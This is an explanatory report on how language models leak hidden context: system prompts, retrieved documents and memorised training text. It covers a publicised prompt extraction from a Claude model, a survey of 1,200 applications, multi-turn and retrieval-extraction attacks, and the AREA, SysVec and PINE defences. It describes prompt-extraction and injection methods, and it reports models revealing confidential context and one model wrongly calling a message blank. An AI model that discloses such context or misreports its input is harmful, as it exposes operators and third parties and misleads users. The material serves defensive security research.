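# Long context windows and the leakage of hidden context and training data from language models

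## What a model holds in its context window and what it holds in its weights

A large language model is a program that continues text a small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When someone sends a message to an assistant, the product surrounds it with other text that the sender usually does not see, such as instructions from the company behind the service, documents it has just looked up and notes from earlier conversations. The model also retains some passages from its training data closely enough to reproduce them word for word. Either kind of text can appear in an answer when nobody intended it to. Getting a model to output such text is called extraction.

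Early chat models could take in a few pages, while current ones accept the equivalent of several long novels. The effect on the risk of leakage isn't obvious. A longer request contains more that could leak and perhaps offers more ways to trigger a leak, but it may also make individual details harder for the model to find.

### Tokens and the size of the window

Models process text in units called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long word is usually several. For the Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

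The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The input and the answer both count towards the limit, so an input that fills the window leaves no room for a reply. Recent Claude models return an error if the two together would exceed the limit, whereas older ones silently dropped text.

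By late 2026 the leading makers all offered context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens, with at most 128,000 of output, for each of its four latest models, from the small Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. A software directory's entry, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), lists the same limits for the November successor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, states a window of up to 1 million tokens and 64,000 of output. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports that input, reasoning and answer share 1,048,576 tokens. Users can get a far smaller window than the model supports. The Gemini app allows 32,000 tokens to people without a paid plan, according to the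 website AI Toolbox.

Context windows grew quickly. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) reports that OpenAI's models started with 1,024 tokens in GPT-2, doubled that with each generation up to GPT-4, then jumped to around 100,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Sandlund puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold about ten books of that length.

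### How a product assembles one request

A model keeps no record of a conversation between answers, so the product resends everything each time. A typical request starts with the system prompt, in which the operator (the company or developer running the product) sets out how the assistant should behave. Descriptions of the tools the model can call, for instance to search the web or open a file, come next. If the product uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it searches a store of documents and adds whatever looks relevant. Saved memories from past sessions may follow, then the earlier turns of the conversation in full, and finally the new message. The order varies between products.

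Anthropic's *Explore the context window* works through an example for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, which runs in a terminal. In this simulated session the user asks for a fix to a login bug, and the request looks like this:

| Part of the request | Tokens | What the terminal shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Nothing |
| Notes saved from earlier sessions | 680 | Nothing |
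| Working directory, operating system and similar details | 280 | Nothing |
| Names of external tools | 120 | Nothing |
| One-line descriptions of skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) | 450 | Nothing |
| The user's standing preferences | 320 | Nothing |
| The project's own instructions | 1,800 | Nothing |
| The user's message | 45 | All of it |

About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, and the user's message is under 1 percent of the total. The share the user can see grows only a little as work proceeds. By the end of the bug fix, the simulation's figures add up to 19,685 tokens, of which the terminal displays 2,245 in full. Another 9,370, mostly the contents of source files, appear only as one-line notices, and the remaining 8,070 do not appear at all. These numbers are illustrative and cover one product, and a shopping assistant or a legal research tool would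 have a different mix.

Everything in the context window reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the system prompt from the user's turn, but those markers are tokens too, and the model processes the text on either side of them in the same way. The interface may hide the system prompt from the user, but the model has the same access to it as to the user's question.

Hidden text is not necessarily secret, either. In the Claude Code example, the project instructions and source files belong to the user, who can open them at any time. Reciting them back to the user would harm nobody, but sending them to a stranger could.

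Some products keep material out of the window until the model needs it. By default, Claude Code lists only the names of external tools and loads a full description on demand. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, similarly loads daily memory files on demand on ordinary turns, though it can insert recent ones at startup. Claude Code can also hand a job to a subagent, a separate model run with its own window. In the simulation, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main model can't recite those files from its context because they never entered it. It may still be able to fetch them, so keeping text out of the window reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it.

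When a context window fills up, a product may replace the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loses most of the exact wording of earlier exchanges and tool results when this happens, but reloads the system prompt, project instructions and saved notes in full. A long session can therefore lose much of what the user said while keeping the operator's instructions in full.

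### How attention works

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, relates tokens to one another through an operation called attention. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the model is looking for at that point in the text, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value for the information that a match passes on. The operation is

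Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The raised T means that K's rows become columns, so multiplying Q by the result gives a score for every pair of tokens. The score is high when the query and key point the same way. The number d is how many entries each key has, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that one token gets all the weight.

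Softmax then turns a row of scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into shares:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, which makes every share positive. The division makes the shares add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V gives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. When a model generates text, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

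Because attention shares sum to 1, each added token reduces the shares of the others, an effect called attention dilution. A few tokens, normally including the first, receive a very large share regardless of their content and are called attention sinks. Services often store keys and values for reuse in a KV cache, which creates its own risks when different users share it.

Nothing in the formula records who wrote a token or who may see it. If a model declines to repeat its system prompt, it does so because training has shaped the numbers used in the calculation. This learned tendency is not backed by a barrier like the one an operating system puts around a protected file.

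Attention copies text well. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 attention heads (separate copies of the operation, each with its own learned numbers) in Mistral-7B, a small open model. Most of the attention outside the sinks went to nearby text. A few heads, mainly in the middle and later layers, attended to much earlier text, found an earlier occurrence of the current word and copied what came after it. An assistant needs this ability to quote a contract accurately, and could presumably use it just as well to recite a system prompt.

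The formula also ignores order, so shuffling the keys together with their values does not change the weighted average. Position encoding adds order by marking each token with its place in the sequence. In the common rotary version, as Oskin explains it, the model splits each key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The pairs that complete a rotation every few tokens let the model distinguish neighbouring tokens, and those that take thousands of tokens let it distinguish regions of a document. In the two small models Oskin measured, only the slowly rotating pairs still mattered beyond the nearest few thousand tokens, so the models matched a distant word by its identity and approximate position.

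Full attention compares every token with every other, so a context ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Sandlund notes that many recent models reach a million tokens by mixing full attention with kinds of layer that need less computation. Findings about attention in a small open model may not apply in detail to these mixed models.

### Text in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Training gradually changes the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of its training text. This process is not intended to store documents, but the model becomes good enough at predicting some passages, especially those that recur often in the data, to continue them exactly. Researchers call this memorisation.

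In the usual test for extraction, the tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and compares the output with the suffix. Extraction is verbatim when the two match token for token over a length fixed in advance, often 50 tokens. It is near-verbatim when they differ by no more than a stated tolerance. One way to measure the difference is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the suffix, then divide by the suffix's length. For a 50-token suffix, a tolerance of 10 percent would allow up to five such edits.

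Near-verbatim matching counts a passage with one changed name or a missing comma, which a strict test would miss. But a looser tolerance also lets through text that anybody could have guessed. For example, a model that correctly continues "January, February, March" has revealed nothing about any particular document. Rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies used about the same suffix length and tolerance.

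A document in the context window is there in full, with a key and a value for each token, and normally drops out when the session ends unless the product saves it. A memorised passage is in the weights only in so far as the model can regenerate it from a cue, but it is present in every copy of the model, for every user and session, and removing it means changing the weights. A passage in an answer can come from either place. If a product has fetched a chapter of a novel and the model then quotes it, the quotation is not evidence of memorisation, so a fair test of memorisation has to keep the text the model is expected to produce out of the window.

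### Who might receive the text

In the most familiar case, hidden context leaks to the assistant's user. The text may be the operator's system prompt, which a competitor might want to read, or a retrieved document that the user has no right to open. Showing users their own saved memories may be unwelcome, but it discloses nothing new to them.

A second user of the same service could also receive them if the product mixes up users' stored memories, retrieves from a shared collection without checking permissions, or shares a cache carelessly. The leak then harms another customer, who may never learn of it.

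An outsider without an account can also obtain what is in a model's context, through prompt injection. The outsider puts instructions into a web page, email or document that the model will later read, and the model follows them as though they came from someone with authority. If the model can also send messages or open web addresses, it can pass on whatever is in its context. The user may only have asked for a summary of the day's mail.

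Memorised training text can reach more people than text in a context window, because anyone with access to the model can try to extract it. Extraction exposes authors and people named in the training data, many of whom will never have used the product.

### How length could raise leakage, or lower it

The simplest reason to expect longer inputs to leak more is that they contain more information. Suppose a request holds n confidential items, and each has the same chance p of appearing in the answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, this is about 10 percent for ten items and 63 percent for a hundred, although the risk to each item is still 1 percent. Larger windows also tend to be given more material. For example, Anthropic documents an optional Claude Code setting that loads full tool descriptions at the start if they fit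 within 10 percent of the window, which allows up to 20,000 tokens in a window of 200,000 and up to 100,000 in a window of a million.

Models might also follow confidentiality rules less reliably as the context grows. An operator typically states such a rule once, near the start, in a sentence or two. After several hundred thousand more tokens, those few words compete with many others for attention, and training may have included few examples with a rule so far back. If this is what happens, adding harmless filler should be enough to raise the leak rate for a secret already in the context.

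A longer context window also gives an attacker more room. Models pick up patterns from the text in their context, and a million-token window can hold a very large number of invented exchanges in which an assistant reveals information it should withhold. On this account, the attack depends on the content of the added text, and the same amount of unrelated text would have little effect.

Very long inputs may also disrupt how a model handles position. Oskin gives trained limits of 32,768 tokens for Mistral-7B and 131,072 for the similarly small Llama-3.1-8B. Past its limit, a model has to process combinations of rotary angles that were absent from its training, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. If this causes a failure, the point of failure should depend on the trained length, so the two models should break down at different points on the same input.

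A simpler effect could outweigh all of this, because a longer context makes any one item harder to recall. Oskin hid passages in long documents and asked models to find them from descriptions that shared no words with the passages. The models found 95 percent of the passages near the question, but only between 0 and 16 percent of those 32,000 or 128,000 tokens away. A model with 70 billion weights did no better than the small ones. The models could still find distant passages that shared a distinctive word with the question.

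Larger commercial models hold up better on some tasks. Sandlund gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On RULER, which mostly tests finding planted items, the model scored 0.954 at both the shortest and longest lengths. On OOLONG-synth, which asks for totals and comparisons across a whole document, its score fell from 0.718 to 0.479. OOLONG-synth had only 30 questions at each length, so small changes between lengths mean little, but the overall drop is large. These results suggest that a secret someone can ask for by name probably stays reachable in a long context, though one that has to be pieced together from scattered remarks may get safer.

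The chance of a leak is the chance that the model recalls an item, multiplied by the chance that it discloses the item once recalled. A longer context could lower the first chance and raise the second, and the mechanism doesn't determine which effect will be larger. The model also has to recall any confidentiality rule, which often shares no words with the request that ought to trigger it. For example, "Do not disclose personal data" has no word in common with "what number did Maria give payroll?" If Oskin's finding extends to rules, which the experiments did not test, the model could still recall a distant secret when asked about it, but no longer recall the rule protecting it.

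### Why length has to vary on its own

Suppose an assistant with 300,000 tokens in its context window reveals part of its system prompt. The same request might have worked just as well with 3,000 tokens, so the incident isn't evidence about the effect of context length unless someone also tries the request in a short context. Comparing different incidents doesn't help much, because longer real conversations usually also have more secrets, more turns, and a more persistent user.

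In a proper test of whether context length affects leakage, the experimenter keeps the model, secret, rule and request the same, adds unrelated filler, and repeats the trial many times at each of several lengths. The experimenter counts leaks per secret, so that a longer context can't raise the rate just by containing more material to leak. To find out whether an attacker's text works because of its length or its content, the experimenter replaces it with the same number of harmless tokens.

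Filler placed between the secret and the question increases both the total length and the distance over which the model has to recall the secret, while filler placed before the secret increases only the total length. A good design therefore tests both placements. Adding length can also change the task itself. In OOLONG-synth, a longer document contains more items to count, so part of GPT-5.4's decline may reflect a harder counting task.

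## System prompts recovered from deployed assistants

In November 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a text on GitHub, presenting it as the full system prompt of Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. The model had been out for little more than two hours, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The text has 953,659 characters, while the version Anthropic published the same day has 31,881.

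Google's rule of thumb for Gemini is four characters per token, which puts the two texts at roughly 238,000 and 8,000 tokens. The longer one would overflow a 200,000-token window before the user typed anything, unless its tokens averaged nearly 4.8 characters. That is unlikely, because about a third of the text defines tools, and the brackets and quotation marks in such definitions tend to use extra tokens. The longer text would fill just under a quarter of Fable 5.2's million-token window.

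Earlier disclosures were much smaller. The table combines figures from the same article with those in 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026).

| Model | Disclosed text, characters | Approximate tokens | Built-in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 120,000 | 30,000 | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 275,000 | 69,000 | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 953,659 | 238,000 | 128 |

*Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, by the security company Penligent, gives the size of the Fable 5.1 file as 269 KB. At 1,024 bytes per kilobyte, that is about 275,000 bytes, so the two reports agree. Anthropic's published version grew only from about 27,000 characters in Fable 5.1 to 31,881 in Fable 5.2. The eightfold growth of the disclosed text since Fable 5 may be partly an artefact, because the three captures may cover different products or have different features switched on.

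### Whether one request holds all of it

Probably no single request contains the whole Fable 5.2 text. 凤凰网 divides it into about 196,000 characters of rules on behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 characters of tool definitions, and 428,000 characters of manuals for 44 skills, including one for booking a restaurant table by phone. The definition of one tool, which builds small web applications, is 37,794 characters long, longer than Anthropic's entire published prompt.

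In Anthropic's walk-through, Claude Code starts with one-line descriptions of skills. If the model loads each of the 44 manuals only when needed, a typical request shrinks by about 107,000 tokens, and the remaining tokens, about 131,000, fit in a 200,000-token window. If the tool definitions also load on demand, about 49,000 tokens remain. Even that is more than ten times the 4,200-token system prompt in Anthropic's illustrative session. Either the real product's prompt is much longer than the illustration's, or Pliny's text combines blocks that don't all apply to the same session.

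The comparison with the published prompt isn't like for like either. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps but not the one for Claude Code. The published app prompts are also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, its answer included detailed rules that appear nowhere in the published text, along with an explanation that blocks for particular features and tools follow the core prompt, depending on what the session has enabled. The thirtyfold gap therefore reflects both a difference between products and text that Anthropic left out.

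### Telling a true copy from an invented or outdated one

A model's account of its own context is weak evidence because the model may summarise the text or make it up. A user of the forum Hacker News asked Claude for its system prompt and reported that, according to the model's visible reasoning, some sections of the answer were verbatim and others were summaries.

A logging proxy is a better method for a program that runs on the user's own machine. Commenters in the same discussion point out that such a proxy, which sits between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and records the traffic, captures the prompt and the tool definitions exactly as Claude Code sends them. This bypasses the model, so if Pliny obtained the Fable 5.2 text that way, the episode is not evidence of how readily the model discloses its instructions.

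Without a traffic log, a reader can compare the disclosed text with the published version, but for Fable 5.2 the published version covers at most 3.3 percent of the disclosed text. Comparing separate captures is more useful. For *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) used a copy from a different public repository than Pliny's. A close match between two such copies would make it unlikely that the text was invented, provided neither repository had copied the other.

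Recovered prompts can also be checked against the model's behaviour. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner, with a sample reply that proposes a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the request, the model proposed the axolotl in nearly the same words. An arbitrary detail like that could also confirm an unpublished passage. A model's denial is much weaker evidence. 凤凰网 describes how Pliny put a remark about liking turtles into a hidden tag that accompanies each message on Claude's website. Claude twice replied that the message was blank, but when Pliny asked it to guess the animal, it answered "turtle".

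A genuine copy can also be out of date. Willison's archive of the published prompts includes two revisions to Opus 4's prompt that Anthropic made without changing the model's version number, and Breunig found rewritten formatting rules between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Some copies can be dated by the events they mention. Hacker News commenters quote a passage about Anthropic restoring access to Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, so any copy with that passage must be from July or later. According to one commenter, Opus 5's prompt also places the model a tier below Fable and Mythos, and the absence of that ranking would help identify an older Opus prompt passed off as current.

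### A survey of 1,200 applications

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often prompts leak, which a few famous disclosures can't show. The researchers tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose the applications to cover a range of popularity, function and category. They took attack messages from public security communities and sent each one ten times.

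A leak is hard to confirm when outsiders cannot see the true prompt. Where the researchers could contact the developer, they asked the developer to confirm it. Otherwise, the same content had to appear in at least seven of ten replies, and two researchers who read the logs separately had to agree that the prompt had leaked. By this standard, 1,064 applications (89 percent) leaked their prompts. Rates ranged from 81 to 93.5 percent across the platforms.

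The repetition rule screens out instructions that a model invents only once, but a model might invent the same plausible instructions repeatedly, especially for an application with an obvious purpose. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications*, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue, reports that 368 developers were notified, so most of the 1,064 cases presumably rest on that rule. The rate also describes persistent attackers, since an application counted as leaking if even one message worked reliably.

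All the leaking prompts revealed how the application worked, in enough detail to copy it. Far fewer contained anything more sensitive:

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and workflow details | 5.1% | 54 |
| Private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access keys and similar secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
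| The platform's rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

One popular travel planner's system prompt contained an access key for the Amap mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

About 52 percent of the leaking applications had an explicit instruction against disclosure. Such instructions evidently fail often, and emphatic ones can backfire, but measuring how much protection they give would require knowing how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one. The survey also did not vary the length of the context, so any effect of length would have to be measured against its already high leak rates.

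### Why a written warning loses to a direct request

To find out why warnings fail, Yang and colleagues ran 200,000 trials on each of three small open models, combining 10 system prompts, 100 warnings and 200 attack messages. They measured how the answer divided its attention between the warning and the attack:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention per token of the warning, and A_adv is the average attention per token of the attack. When an attack succeeded, the ratio of A_def to A_adv tended to be low from the first token of the answer. The researchers call this attention drift.

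The attack's tokens and the warning's tokens had nearly equal internal representations at the start. A gap opened when the model matched queries against keys, because the attack's tokens were a better match for what the model was about to write. Softmax then widened the gap, because a token whose score is one point higher gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

Attention drift is different from attention dilution. Within one attention head, the weights on the warning and the attack share a denominator, which cancels out of their ratio. Filler that leaves the scores unchanged would shrink both weights without changing DAR. Added length would have to change the scores to increase the attack's weight relative to the warning's.

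The researchers' defence, AREA, is designed to restore attention to the warning by adding a soft prompt after it. The soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors that take the place of word vectors. Training adjusts them to increase attention from the first token of the answer to the warning, produce a fixed refusal when someone asks for the prompt, and keep answers to ordinary questions close to the undefended model's.

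An AI judge scored the leaks from 1 to 10. The three models' average scores ranged from 4.73 to 6.14 with a written warning alone, and from 1.40 to 2.06 with AREA. Response quality on ordinary questions fell by less than a point for each model. These results don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because AREA also trains the refusal directly.

One attack put a long stretch of harmless text before the request. It scored 6.93 without a defence and 1.22 with AREA. Attacks using other methods scored between 6.09 and 7.54 without a defence, so the long-prefix attack's score was not unusual. However, the researchers did not compare it with a short version of the same request.

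AREA was less effective against an attacker who could compare each output with the true prompt and keep the best attempts, which real attackers can't do. After 90 rounds, the outputs were fairly close to the prompt in meaning but mostly paraphrased it. AREA also needs about nine minutes of training per prompt on a high-end chip, and access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model usually doesn't have. The researchers tested it on open models and on three agents they set up themselves, so its effect on the commercial platforms they surveyed is unknown.

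### The two-turn experiment of 2024

*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that models become more likely to leak hidden text as a conversation continues. The study tested ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model answered questions about news, finance, law or medicine using short documents in its prompt. The first message combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text. A second message claimed that the model had forgotten to comply, then repeated the request. An answer counted as a leak if it reproduced at least 90 percent of either the instructions or the documents, measured by word overlap.

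The average leak rate rose from 17.7 percent after the opening message to 86.2 percent after the follow-up. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6 to 99.9 percent. Human reviewers checked a small sample and confirmed only 64 percent of the leaks that the measure flagged in the first turn but 96 percent of those in the second, which suggests that the true rise was, if anything, larger.

The experiment had only two turns, so length can't explain much of the rise. A comparison on a smaller sample suggests that the wording of the follow-up mattered. Attempts succeeded 47.2 percent of the time when the follow-up only repeated the request, and 86.5 percent when it also accused the model of forgetting. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user challenges it. With all their prompt-level defences combined, the success rate for the commercial models fell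 to 5.3 percent.

Those models are now several generations old. In the 2026 study, Yang and colleagues attacked their three agents at different turns of conversations. The agents ran on Qwen3-30B, a newer open model. AREA and a rival defence kept leakage well below the undefended level at every turn tested, though this result covers only one model.

### Whether instructions fade in long conversations

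Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a system prompt's influence fades over a conversation, in *You Can't Steal Nothing*. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt and up to 14 earlier rounds of questions and answers, then asked a test question. An AI judge scored how well the answer met the prompt's requirements, on a scale from 1 to 10. The score fell as rounds accumulated, most steeply after the eighth, and by round 15 every answer got the minimum of 1.

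Forgetting alone does not explain a result this poor. A model that had forgotten its instructions should score about as well as one that never had any, and the same team put that score at 3.49 for the related Llama-3-8B. By round 15, Llama-2 was repeating irrelevant text at random, which suggests a general breakdown. Its context window holds only 4,096 tokens, and a long prompt plus 14 exchanges may have exceeded that limit. When the researchers removed the prompt's text and supplied its effect in another form, the score at round 15 was 7.74. Exceeding the limit can explain both results only if removing the prompt brought the conversation back within it.

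The test also measured whether the model followed its instructions, not whether it leaked them. Newer evidence on fading is indirect. According to Willison, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a new rule that if Claude has declined to reproduce lyrics, it should keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic evidently thinks the rule is needed, but the rule doesn't measure how often refusals give way. The case for fading in current models therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and one experiment with a small model from 2023.

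### Replacing the prompt with a vector

The other form that Cao and colleagues used is their defence, SysVec, which removes the system prompt from the context window. A transformer passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. SysVec adds one learned vector partway up:

output = later layers(h + αv)

Here h is the output of the earlier layers, v is the learned vector, and α sets its strength. To train v, the researchers collected a model's answers to 800 questions with and without the written prompt. They adjusted v, without changing the model's weights, until the model was more likely to produce the answers it had given with the prompt than those it had given without it. An attacker can still ask for the instructions, but the context no longer contains their text for the model to copy.

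On Llama-3-8B, SysVec cut the score for the most successful attack from 8.43 to 3.56 out of 10. The remaining leakage comes from the model's behaviour, which reveals something about the instructions it follows. An attacker with access to the model's output probabilities could also imitate the vector. After 5,000 queries, the researchers built an imitation that scored 6.89 for following the prompt, against 7.80 for the original, but they could not turn it back into a useful written prompt.

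Training took about 27 minutes per prompt on one high-end chip, and every edit to the prompt requires more training. Adding back a missing fifth of one prompt took about 15 minutes when the researchers started from the existing vector. After training, the model no longer has to process the prompt for each request. With answers of ordinary length, this saving made up for the training after roughly 700 to 3,200 queries.

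Studies disagree on how much SysVec reduces response quality. Cao and colleagues found almost no loss on Llama-3-8B, where it scored 7.32 and the written prompt scored 7.35. When Yang and colleagues tested SysVec on the similar Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 4.36, while AREA scored 7.13. Cao's team used five applications and drew its training and test questions from the same generator, whereas Yang's team used 50 prompts and argues that a finite set of examples can't cover everything a complex prompt requires. The longest prompt Cao's team timed had 996 tokens. A single vector seems unlikely to preserve the exact names and parameters of 128 tools, so a prompt like Fable 5.2's would probably have to stay largely in text.

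### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, had already given the problem its own category in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. For 2026 it renamed the category "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh to eighth place. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains that the old name implied a narrow problem. The new category also covers tool definitions, developer instructions and policy text fetched from a document store, any of which an attacker might extract. Under this definition, the category includes the tool and skill sections of the Fable 5.2 text as well as its core rules.

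OWASP's 2025 entry argues that disclosure matters little in itself. A system prompt should be neither a secret nor a security control, so putting a password in the prompt is a mistake even if nobody extracts it. An application that relies on the model to check permissions is unsafe whether or not an attacker has read the rules. Attackers can also work out many of the rules by watching what the application refuses. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, the 2026 advice is to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to enforce access rules elsewhere.

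Disclosure matters partly because it makes other attacks easier. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition treats exposure as an amplifier because knowing the rules helps an attacker target a prompt injection, and knowing the tools helps them see what they can misuse. Severity therefore ranges from informational to critical. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the programming assistant Windsurf that let attackers use details from a leaked prompt to abuse a web-reading tool and steal configuration files. Disclosure also harms developers by letting competitors copy their work, even if the prompt contains no password.

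How much a leaked rule helps an attacker depends on what enforces it. According to 凤凰网, commands for deleting files return an error by default when Fable 5.2 works on a user's connected computer. If software outside the model imposes that block, an attacker gains little from knowing about it. Claude must also ignore messages claiming that Anthropic has lifted its restrictions. That rule depends on the model's compliance, and an attacker who has read its wording can look for a message it doesn't cover.

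## Retrieved documents and stored memories recited to the user

A system prompt is usually the same for every customer, but the documents and memories that accompany it often concern particular people. A hospital's assistant may look up a patient's notes, and a personal assistant may keep a record of its user's debts. Leaking this material can therefore do more harm than leaking the system prompt.

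### How a private document becomes text the model can copy

Retrieval-augmented generation begins before anyone asks a question. The operator's software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred tokens long. A separate program called an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a message arrives, the embedding model converts that too, and the software finds the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the message's. It pastes their text into the request, usually ahead of the user's message. The language model then chooses each token of its answer according to the probabilities

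p(xᵢ | R(q), q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the user's message, R(q) is the text retrieved for it, and x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far.

A database can check who is asking for a document, but once the software pastes a chunk of that document into the context window, the chunk is ordinary text with no such check. The user's message determines which chunks the software fetches and also serves as the model's instructions for using them. An attacker can therefore name a topic to retrieve chunks about it and, in the same message, ask the model to repeat them.

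### How much of the retrieved text comes back

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this attack in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. They filled a document store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after November 1, 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then sent 230 messages that each combined a question with a request to copy out the retrieved text. The questions came from an older public collection because the researchers assumed the attacker would know nothing about the store.

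They scored the copies with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A perfect copy scores 100.

| Model | Weights, billions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat | 7 | 80.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7 | 79.1 |
| SOLAR | 10.7 | 46.1 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 70.5 |
| WizardLM | 13 | 74.9 |
| Llama2-Chat | 13 | 83.6 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 8 × 7 | 80.9 |
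| Platypus2-Instruct | 70 | 83.4 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 | 89.6 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 72 | 99.2 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The three Llama2 models support this, since they differ mainly in size and the larger ones score higher. The pattern is weaker across model families. The 13-billion-parameter Llama2 copied as well as the 70-billion-parameter Platypus2, and SOLAR did much worse than either of the smallest models.

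Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, made a bigger difference. In four pairs of models that differed only in this training, the tuned versions scored 65.76 points higher on average. The tuned models leaked because they followed the request to copy. Such a request has little effect on an untuned model, which only continues the text it is given.

The researchers also attacked OpenAI's GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers build by writing instructions and uploading files. The simple request failed, so they wrote one that referred to the product's file-search tool. By March 2024, the new request had extracted text from the files of all 25 GPTs they tried, which covered fields such as law, finance and medicine. It worked on the first message for 17 of them and on the second for the other eight. Each message yielded about 750 words on average.

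To find out how much of a store an attacker could rebuild, they asked two GPTs to generate 100 questions about their own material, then used each question in an attack. From a GPT built on the Harry Potter series, they recovered 41.73 percent of the first book, or about 32,000 of its 77,000 words. From one built on the Wikipedia articles, they recovered 3.22 percent of the text, or about 50,000 of 1,569,000 words. The Wikipedia percentage is lower, even though the attack recovered more words, because that store was twenty times as large.

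The Wikipedia result is the clearer evidence of a leak from the document store. In the tests on open models, the Llama2 models scored about 9 points higher when the store held Harry Potter instead of new Wikipedia articles, probably because they had partly memorised the novels. Memorisation may also have helped in the GPT experiment.

### Whether position explains the copying

Qi and colleagues also varied the amount of retrieved text from 128 to 4,096 tokens, using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model copied more characters when it was given more text, partly because there was more to copy. For the same total length, it copied more from one long chunk than from eight short ones. When a chunk was incomplete, the model tended to continue it with text of its own instead of moving on to the next chunk.

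The position of the request also mattered. The researchers lined up 16 chunks and placed the copying request in each of the 15 gaps in turn. The model copied most when the request was near either end and least when it was in the middle, with the lowest point somewhat past halfway. They suggest that this is because rotary position encoding favours recent text, while text near the beginning gains influence because every later token can draw on it.

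An attacker's request usually comes at the end of the context, which is one of the favoured places. The researchers therefore suspected that models follow it partly because of its position, and fail to distinguish it from the operator's legitimate instructions. They tested a defence based on this idea, Position-Insensitive Encoding (PINE). It groups the retrieved documents with the user's message, so that the model processes them without regard to their order, and keeps the system prompt outside the group.

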